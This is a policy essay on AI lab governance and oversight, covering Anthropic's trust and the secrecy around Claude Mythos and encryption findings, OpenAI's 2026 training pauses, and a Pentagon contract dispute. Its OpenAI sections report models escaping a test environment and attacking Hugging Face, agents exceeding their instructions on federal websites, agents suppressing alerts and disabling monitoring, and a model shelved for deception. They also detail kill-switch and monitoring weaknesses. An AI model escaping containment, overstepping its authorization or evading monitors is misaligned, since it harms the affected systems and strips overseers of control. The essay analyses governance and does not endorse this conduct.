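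In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that founder control may be useful when a company first sells shares, but they object to making it permanent. A founder's abilities may fade, the market may change, and the founder may sell so much stock that bad decisions cost them very little. Even then, the founder has personal reasons to keep control. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore favor letting the founder's extra voting power expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend it.

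When Anthropic's founder share ends depends on founders leaving rather than on a date. If three founders stayed, it could last for decades. A fixed term would be easy to add, and ten years would be generous in a business that changes as fast as AI. An extension could require the trust's approval as well as the shareholders', since the public has at least as much reason to care about the founders' performance as shareholders do.

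The founders' pledge to give away most of their equity may help safety, because a smaller stake means a smaller reward for rushing a product out. Bebchuk and Kastiel would worry that it also leaves the founders with too small a share of the losses from bad decisions. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. Giving away 80% would leave about $4 billion, which is still a large incentive.

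### What the stock market can show

Dual-class listings, in which some shares carry more votes than others, have become common. According to figures Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. So did 41% of all companies that went public that year, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

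Ritter also found that technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those with a single class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. This is decent evidence that supervoting shares don't usually ruin a company for its investors.

The better returns aren't good evidence that founder control helps companies, because the most promising companies are probably the ones whose founders can demand control. Investors will accept worse voting terms when they are desperate to own part of a company. Three years is also too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, because they expect the benefits of founder control to fade as a company ages.

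The returns are even weaker evidence about safety. A lab that skipped a month of testing without an accident would look more profitable than one that did the tests. Even if skipping the tests raised the chance of a disaster from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, that lab would usually still look better after three years. To learn whether founder control makes labs safer, we would need to compare what labs did when safety and profit conflicted, and there have been very few such cases.

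### Who the trustees are

Kevin Frazier, a Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thought might help preserve Anthropic's mission or might raise questions about the trustees' independence. Both could be true, because founders who cared about safety would look for trustees who shared their views, and those trustees might find it hard to believe that the founders had gone wrong.

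Any arrangement depends on somebody's character, including one in which founders decide everything. The trust at least spreads that risk across several people who don't work for the company or profit from its success. Their one-year terms also give them regular chances to drop a colleague who isn't doing the job. But nobody outside the trust has a clear duty to step in if all the trustees fail together, as the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's foundation do.

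Mowshowitz makes the more specific complaint that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In October 2026 it had four members and an empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The newest trustee, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

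Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. These four trustees cover the last three fields well, but none has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety specialist, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024. He is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Shah's explanation of Bernanke's appointment suggests how the trust would answer. According to Anthropic, he praised Bernanke's "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" in the financial crisis and called that the standard for trustees. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and a former central banker may be better at judging people under pressure than an expert in neural networks. A trust full of AI researchers might also share too many of the founders' assumptions.

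That answer would be stronger if the directors supplied the missing expertise. In October, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how to run a business that has to prove its products are safe. But neither man is an AI specialist, and they would probably have to rely on the company's staff to explain why a model's test results were reassuring or worrying.

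The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on decisions about AI's risks, and technical knowledge matters more for that work. A trustee who can't tell a weak safety test from a strong one adds little to the chief executive's judgment. The trust could fix much of this by filling its empty seat with someone who has tested advanced models for dangerous behavior, and by nominating another such person for the board. The founders' committee could refuse the board nominee, so the founders' response would be informative.

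## Secrecy over Claude Mythos and the encryption findings

Trustees and directors can judge only the decisions they know about. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers. Later, together with OpenAI, it withheld the details of weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic had a strong reason for secrecy toward the public in both cases, but it is less clear whether that reason also applied to the people who oversee the company.

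### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reported this in the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. One flaw the model found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

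Early signs in training suggested Mythos would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before using it widely inside the company, in case it damaged internal systems. Staff began using Mythos on February 24. In early April, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model to selected organizations for defensive work, in a program called Project Glasswing, rather than release it to the public.

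Anthropic chose the outside launch partners, which its *Project Glasswing* lists as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use.

The White House rejected Anthropic's first attempt to widen the group, a plan to add about 70 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. About 50 organizations had access by then, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute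 is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing new partners with the government, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported.

On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations. That was roughly twice as many partners as the White House had reportedly turned down. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

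Later that month Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with extra safeguards and reserved Mythos 5 for selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The US government then used its export control powers to order all access to both models suspended, so at least one outsider could stop a release. The suspension didn't last, and by September 1 a successor, Fable 5.1, was on general sale. It refuses high-risk cybersecurity requests or passes them to other Claude models, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

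Anthropic's rules did not require it to withhold Mythos. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the company had concluded that those risks remained low. Its leaders still held back a product they could have sold, and people who trust executive judgment over rules written in advance can cite that as good evidence for their view. But Anthropic's rules would also have let a less cautious leader release the model.

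Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", and a company can benefit from telling customers that its product is too powerful to sell. But a little over four months later, OpenAI initially limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It seems unlikely that both labs invented the danger.

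### The encryption findings

Anthropic has published some of its work on breaking encryption. In July 2026 it released an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public. Both will move their own systems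 to the new standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned.

The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

By then the public had spent a confusing week guessing. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the newer standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those same standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said the same day that discoveries by AI companies affected cryptography in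 current use but did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin's price plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official assuring people that they didn't need to hoard food.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already provided some independent support on Thursday, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He said it was unrelated to the attack Anthropic had published on Monday. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, he saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred to the NSA any questions about who had made it and why the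 details were secret.

His confirmation makes it hard to dismiss the findings as publicity. But outsiders still can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, or whether the companies and governments are handling them well.

### How many people can keep a secret?

Anyone who knows a secret may reveal it, deliberately or not. If the secret is a security flaw, early disclosure also helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one way in and defenders have to repair every affected system. By June, Glasswing's partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slow part. Zvi Mowshowitz supported the restricted release, writing in *Claude Mythos* that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would have caused chaos.

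Weak encryption takes even longer to fix than faulty software. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved to the new encryption standards by the end of 2030, so some of these findings may have to stay secret for four years.

A simple calculation shows how the risk grows. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any year, and that nobody's chance depends on anyone else's. If *n* people know, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. (The one-in-a-thousand figure is only illustrative.)

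| People who know | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 62 | 6.0% | 22.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 98.2% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | Over 99.9% |

This supports telling few people, because a secret that 10 people know is fairly safe, while one that 1,000 people know will probably leak within the year.

It gives much less support to excluding overseers. Adding seven directors and five trustees to a circle of 50 (the row for 62 people) raises the risk over a year by 1.1 percentage points. If a leak and a serious mistake by the company would do equal harm, telling all twelve is worthwhile as long as they have more than about a 1.1% chance of preventing such a mistake. If a leak would do ten times as much harm, they need more than an 11% chance. In that case, a company could tell two or three directors instead of all twelve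 people. Once 3,000 people know, adding a dozen overseers raises the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Mythos was closer to that last case. Only about 50 organizations had access, but David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that this meant thousands of people. He said a leak "was bound to happen".

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat on the messaging platform Discord gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was located, using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks, but Lindner took their success as a sign that China probably had access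 too.

The Mercor breach made the next breach easier, so the risks weren't independent, contrary to the calculation's assumption. The leak also had nothing to do with consulting a board. The model's existence first became known because Anthropic left details about it in a publicly accessible database. Better control over contractors and databases would have protected Mythos more than keeping directors uninformed.

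Employees can also reveal that a secret exists without revealing what it is. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports that vague social media posts by staff and claims from researchers who had seen findings alarmed cryptographers before Anthropic published its November attack on the newer standards.

Two companies separately found weaknesses in current encryption, so a third could presumably do the same, and it might not warn anyone. That possibility is a good reason to hurry the repairs. It also reduces the benefit of telling very few people, because even perfect secrecy can't prevent someone else from making the discovery.

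### Mistakes, favors and exclusive access

Secrecy can also hide a company's mistakes. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a risk discussion when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones. It did so in the April system card, but *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* points out that the launch partners had received the model weeks earlier. The post argues that those partners run so much of the internet that an accident at one of them could have affected nearly everyone.

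Whether Anthropic broke its rule depends on what counts as public deployment, which the company didn't define, according to the post. Giving a model to a dozen companies under contract isn't public in the ordinary sense. The complaint is still good, because during those weeks nobody outside Anthropic and those companies could have known there was anything to object to.

Anthropic volunteered some of its own failings in the system card, which runs to more than 240 pages even though the company wasn't selling the model to the public. It admitted discovering late in testing that it had been at risk of underestimating what its models could do and of trusting its methods for monitoring their reasoning too much. A company determined to hide its mistakes wouldn't have published that, but Anthropic still decided what to admit and when.

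A company that controls access can also favor companies it has ties to. The launch partners included two of Anthropic's investors, Amazon and Google, and one of its suppliers, Broadcom. Anyone choosing partners would probably have included those three, since so many businesses depend on their products. It's harder to explain why JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, or why two large security companies got a head start over smaller competitors. The criteria Anthropic gave in June were sensible, but Anthropic also decided who met them.

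Anyone who knew about the encryption findings before December could have profited by betting against Bitcoin or buying shares in cybersecurity companies, which soared that week. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and buyers can't tell how much the company knew at the time because the discovery dates are secret. The dates might help a rival work out how the models made the discoveries, so there may be a good reason to withhold them, but there is much less reason to withhold them from the directors, whose job includes preventing insider trading.

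Mythos also worried people who study AI-enabled coups. With a model that finds and exploits flaws by itself, a small group would need fewer skilled people to disable important systems at a critical moment, or perhaps to take over automated weapons. These researchers also consider exclusive access a risk factor for coups in its own right. Anthropic's leaders had a powerful tool for attack and were also deciding who could use it for defense.

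Defenders of Glasswing can reply that the program reduced the first danger. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and nobody can use those against an updated copy. The program also built working relationships between the lab and the people who would have to respond to an attack. And access wasn't exclusive for long, since the partners included Anthropic's competitors and the NSA had the model. By September, OpenAI had judged its own Astra to be critically dangerous in cybersecurity.

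These replies are fairly convincing about Mythos, but they don't fully answer the worry about access. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, on Anthropic's terms, while Anthropic's staff used it heavily for many kinds of work and tested a version with no safeguards. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic could, in theory, have used the exploits itself. There is no sign that it did, but outsiders had no way to check in the weeks before any partner had the model. A later model might also give its owner a longer and larger lead.

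Telling the government first reduces the danger that a company will misuse a secret, but it also gives the secret to another party with its own interests. The NSA might have preferred to exploit the encryption weaknesses for a while before anyone repaired them, though in public, at least, it pushed for quick repairs.

### Keeping the overseers in the dark

Anthropic has not said who inside the company decided to restrict Mythos, and the system card says only "we decided." The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about how a new model changes its risk assessment, but that is separate from the decision to release the model, and restricting Mythos went beyond what its Responsible Scaling Policy required. The public record doesn't show whether giving partners access to Mythos counted as a transfer that required advance notice to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or whether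 the trustees knew about the model before April.

Even less is known about who approved the decisions on encryption. The joint statement mentions researchers and the US government but no board, trust or committee. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, should have heard if Altman briefed the company's directors, but may not have known if Altman told none of them. The overseers at both companies may have known everything, but the public can't tell.

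Either board could have met, so if either was left out, the need for speed doesn't explain it. Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos and the April announcement, and the companies had known about the encryption weaknesses for some time before they told the public.

Anyone defending secrecy has to justify excluding particular people. Paul Nakasone, whom OpenAI named to its safety committee in 2024, used to run the NSA. OpenAI shared the encryption findings with the government, so doubts about his ability to keep a secret could hardly justify withholding them from him. Christopher Stubbs, a trustee at Anthropic, already advises the US government on national security. If briefing some directors would be a real risk, a company could brief only the directors with security clearances, in a secure room, and let them report to the rest without giving details.

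Overseers often don't need the most dangerous details. A director can judge whether the company has handled a broken algorithm responsibly without knowing how to break it. The director needs to know roughly how serious the weakness is, who has access to the findings, which governments know, and when the company expects to finish its own repairs. A summary like that would be of limited use to an attacker.

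There was no such security reason for keeping ChatGPT's launch from the OpenAI directors who learned of it on social media. That's why it matters to distinguish secrecy toward the public from secrecy toward overseers. A leader who gets used to keeping secrets from the public can easily start keeping them from overseers, and outsiders will have trouble noticing.

Independent evaluators could help where directors lack the time or technical knowledge. Anthropic already let outside groups, including government organizations, test Mythos for dangerous abilities. In its report on the risk that Mythos might act against the company's wishes, Anthropic also promised to ask internal and external reviewers whether it was appropriate to remove certain passages from the public version. Reviewers can't answer that properly without seeing those passages, so the review lets somebody challenge the secrecy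 while the passages stay hidden from the public.

An evaluator working inside the lab could also check the access records to see who had used Mythos and for what. The evaluator would need to be able to take concerns to the board without the chief executive's permission. Otherwise the company could share its secrets with evaluators but keep their findings from the board.

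## OpenAI's pauses during its 2026 security crisis

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI halted work on its most capable models several times and gave up a planned release. Its leaders were deciding to stop, sometimes in an emergency, so the argument from crisis response should be strongest here. But the same leaders were responsible for what the company was running before anything went wrong, and for how closely anyone watched it.

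### The break-in

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains. The models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They targeted it as a possible source of material for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

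OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, gives the company's fullest account of its new precautions. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes that document and the company's earlier incident reports. An internal service became unstable on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. It told the public on July 21, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI investigate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own findings.

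### What OpenAI stopped, and when

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), staff restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

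OpenAI's next pause concerned Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By the next day, it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and had announced the pause in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

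On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. The pause covered the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence from smaller runs that the models would behave as intended. ABC News reported the pause as upcoming, but OpenAI described it in the past tense, so the public probably learned of it when it was over or nearly over.

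On September 20, an agent that was practicing search tasks found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

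According to 日本時事新聞's summary of OpenAI's later account, that wider halt began on September 20. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, put the decision on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI therefore took either a few hours or five days to order the wider halt, and the response would be impressive only if it took a few hours. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT kept running throughout and that OpenAI decided not to restart the affected training run.

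On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

### Who decided

In both August announcements, OpenAI attributes every step to "we" and doesn't mention any individual, a vote, the board, or the Safety and Security Committee. Altman wrote at the time that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", by which he meant before other labs agreed to shared standards, not without his board.

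It is slightly clearer who shelved the release. Altman or a delegate presumably made that decision using evidence from Jain's team, as OpenAI's written procedure provides. Her explanation doesn't show whether Altman had wanted to go ahead.

日本時事新聞 reports that *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the committee oversight of decisions at every stage, and that the internal Safety Advisory Group may review them too. We therefore know who is responsible in general, but not what the committee did in July, August or September. It could have asked for a pause, approved one afterwards, or learned of one from the news. The two delays that its chair, Zico Kolter, described in his May testimony came before those months.

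OpenAI did tell some outsiders. It gave one outlet the news about Astra's abilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it warned the federal agencies whose websites its agents had searched. The public learned of the September escape five days after it happened.

### The case for discretion

OpenAI's leaders stopped valuable work quickly, and there is no sign that they waited for a vote. They restricted work on Astra within about a day of concluding that it might be critically dangerous. They also abandoned a training run and gave up a product launch. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Altman and Brockman later said that the halt in training and evaluation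 had hurt the company competitively, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A board that worried mainly about investors might have argued over each step for weeks.

The pauses are evidence that executives can act against their company's short-term interests. But OpenAI was already overseen by a foundation, a safety committee and two attorneys general. OpenAI's chief executive doesn't need their permission to order a halt, and none of them is known to have slowed one, so removing them would not have helped OpenAI on the night of August 6.

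OpenAI's written rules also deserve some of the credit. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown on Astra. Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, went beyond what their rules required when they restricted Mythos. OpenAI's leaders may have done the same with the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run, since they wrote that they needed an approach broader than the existing framework.

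OpenAI was also under scrutiny when it paused. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had begun investigating after the break-in, and lawmakers were pressing labs to slow down. The pauses therefore don't show what OpenAI's chief executive would do without that scrutiny.

OpenAI remained competitive despite the pauses. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted that the model matched Anthropic's new Fable model on one index of general ability and was three points behind on another. These results make the pauses look like a smaller sacrifice than they must have seemed in September, and they weaken the claim that a lab which stops to check its work will lose the race.

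### Who needs the power to stop

The September escape is a useful test of what lets a lab halt work quickly. A month earlier, OpenAI had given its safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to establish that a most-serious alert, one suggesting a model had crossed a critical security boundary, was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity.

On September 20, someone was looking at the alert within about 18 minutes, but the job ran on for more than two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. If so, giving Altman more authority would not have helped.

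The August rule also lets several teams order a pause without first reaching the chief executive. That is sensible, because a model can misbehave at any hour and the people watching it know most about what it is doing. Proponents of concentrated discretion are right that someone must be able to give an order immediately, but OpenAI got closer to that by giving more people the authority to pause.

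### The conditions that led to the break-in

Critics can answer that OpenAI's leaders deserve limited praise for handling an emergency they created. The company ran a test with reduced safeguards in an environment that couldn't contain the models. It has acknowledged that before the break-in it did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Afterwards it removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing access privileges.

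Removing some safeguards is defensible, because a test of a model's ability to attack computers isn't worth much if the model refuses to try. But safety then depends almost entirely on isolating the model and monitoring it. OpenAI's leaders may not have known about each weakness, but they were responsible for making sure that somebody did.

A board probably would not have found the technical flaw, which the company's own security staff had missed. But a director with some experience of AI testing could have asked what would happen if the models got out and who would notice, and insisted on an answer before the test began. Starting the test was a go decision, so waiting a week for better monitoring would have done no harm beyond the delay.

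The restart raises the same problem. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Condon reported. It named no outsider who had to agree. Kolter's committee may have had a say, but its contract is unpublished, so we can't tell whether it covers restarting a training run. The directors had eleven days to examine the repairs if the wider halt lasted from September 20 to October 1, and most of a week if it began on September 25. If they were left out, the need for speed can't explain it.

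OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its isolation, but the August repairs did not stop the agent from getting out in September. The monitoring worked much better this time, and OpenAI judged the incident less serious than the earlier one. Still, OpenAI had been wrong about whether its repairs were sufficient, so an outside check of the next set would have been worthwhile.

### California's lawsuit

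On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he says makes it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. Bonta also called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

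OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He cited the technical and independent reports that followed the break-in, the stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office.

Pusateri is right that other labs have had trouble, as Anthropic and Meta also disclosed attacks by their models that summer. But ABC News reported in August that OpenAI's case was the only one in which a model had escaped from a closed test. In the others, the company had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. If every lab has the problem, that is a reason for rules covering all of them, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

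OpenAI's statements support part of Bonta's case, since it has admitted the reduced safeguards and the incomplete monitoring. They don't establish that it knew the safeguards were inadequate, or that it deceived anyone, which he will have to prove. Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October admission that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If disclosures mostly lead to lawsuits, a lab's lawyers will advise it to disclose less. A legal duty to report such incidents would reduce that problem, because labs would then be penalized for staying silent too.

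The suit is a structural check, but a slow one. Bonta filed it more than four months after the break-in and more than six weeks after OpenAI restarted training.

### The new rules

OpenAI has changed how it starts and stops work on its strongest models. The table sorts the main changes by how they affect decisions to start and to stop.

| Rule | Starting or continuing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Staff document a frontier training run's safety before continuing it | Slower | No change |
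| A model must pass a safety review before employees use it in ordinary work, and another before release | Slower | No change |
| Frontier training runs without internet access, and a job stops automatically if a model gets online | Slower to set up | Faster |
| Teams pause work behind a top-level alert unless they can rule it out in 30 minutes | No change | Faster |
| A central system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | No change | Faster |
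| Outside assessors work inside the company | No direct effect | No direct effect |

This is roughly the pattern that the arithmetic of go and stop decisions recommends. OpenAI's leaders adopted it themselves, which counts in their favor.

The documentation rule is the least settled. OpenAI proposed it only three days before resuming training. Ideally the documents would be "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings surprises. Even a weak safety case could be useful if someone independent had to accept it, but if the people who want to continue the run also judge it, it will mostly reflect their own confidence.

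The staged reviews fill a bigger gap, because a review held only before public release would come too late to prevent an accident inside the company. While a model is in the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it thinks it can't yet count on alignment to prevent harm. Once employees use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Executives can still revise both the reviews and the documentation rule unless the board intervenes, so these rules restrain a leader mainly for as long as the leader accepts them.

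The central halt, which OpenAI calls Control Room, dates from November. It works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers building a stop button into each program. The 35 seconds come from a delay in checking whether a job still has permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce that delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the models in frontier research jobs stop producing output.

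With this system, the September job might have stopped in about 19 minutes if the person responding had ordered the halt at once: 15 minutes for the alert, three for the person to start looking and less than one for the halt. Nearly all of that delay would come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do, and the automatic stop removes the human part of it in the most obvious cases. Neither system helps if an agent has suppressed the alert, as some of OpenAI's agents did, and Control Room couldn't reach a stolen copy running on someone else's machines.

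OpenAI could strengthen these rules by letting anyone on call stop a frontier job but requiring Kolter's committee to approve resuming training after a containment failure. The chief executive would lose only the power to declare the emergency over.

OpenAI's leaders have argued that a lab's own rules aren't enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing risk and called for mandatory national requirements. Jakub Pachocki, now the chief scientist, thinks OpenAI will hold back on its own when it needs to but cannot manage the danger alone, according to a paraphrase by Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only the handful of labs at the frontier, which makes it less likely that he favored them as a way to burden smaller rivals,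 as large companies sometimes do. These requests for limits make unlimited discretion harder to defend, because they come from the people who have it.

### Assessors inside the company

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside groups that will assess its work from within. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz calls the groups "somewhat embedded".

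The assessors can't stop a release or a training run themselves. They can only alert someone who can, so timing matters. If a group finds a serious problem in a model's tests but publishes it two months after the release, the finding may only help with the next model. Redactions are easier to justify than delays, since a detailed description of a weakness in OpenAI's defenses could help an attacker. A fair compromise would let OpenAI delay publication but not its safety committee's access to the findings.

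OpenAI had already disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, Axios, 2026). Any employee can now propose that the company publish an incident. If people disagree, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides.

Outsiders don't have to accept OpenAI's decision. In September, before the agreements, Transluce said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and Transluce could publish it without asking anyone. As an assessor, Transluce will see far more, but if it finds something similar in OpenAI's records, the company may be able to redact part of the finding and ask Transluce to wait before publishing the rest.

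## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to give up its last two limits on military use of Claude. Dario Amodei refused, and the government tried to cut the company off from much of its business. Supporters of concentrated executive discretion can cite this as a case of one executive standing up to the government, and argue that a divided board, or one that answered to investors, would have given in.

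### The demand and the deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its military terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of weapons that kill without a human decision.

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. In the fall of 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which limited Claude's use in running lethal weapons and in surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons, and that Congress had written surveillance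 law before AI changed what surveillance could do. He and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

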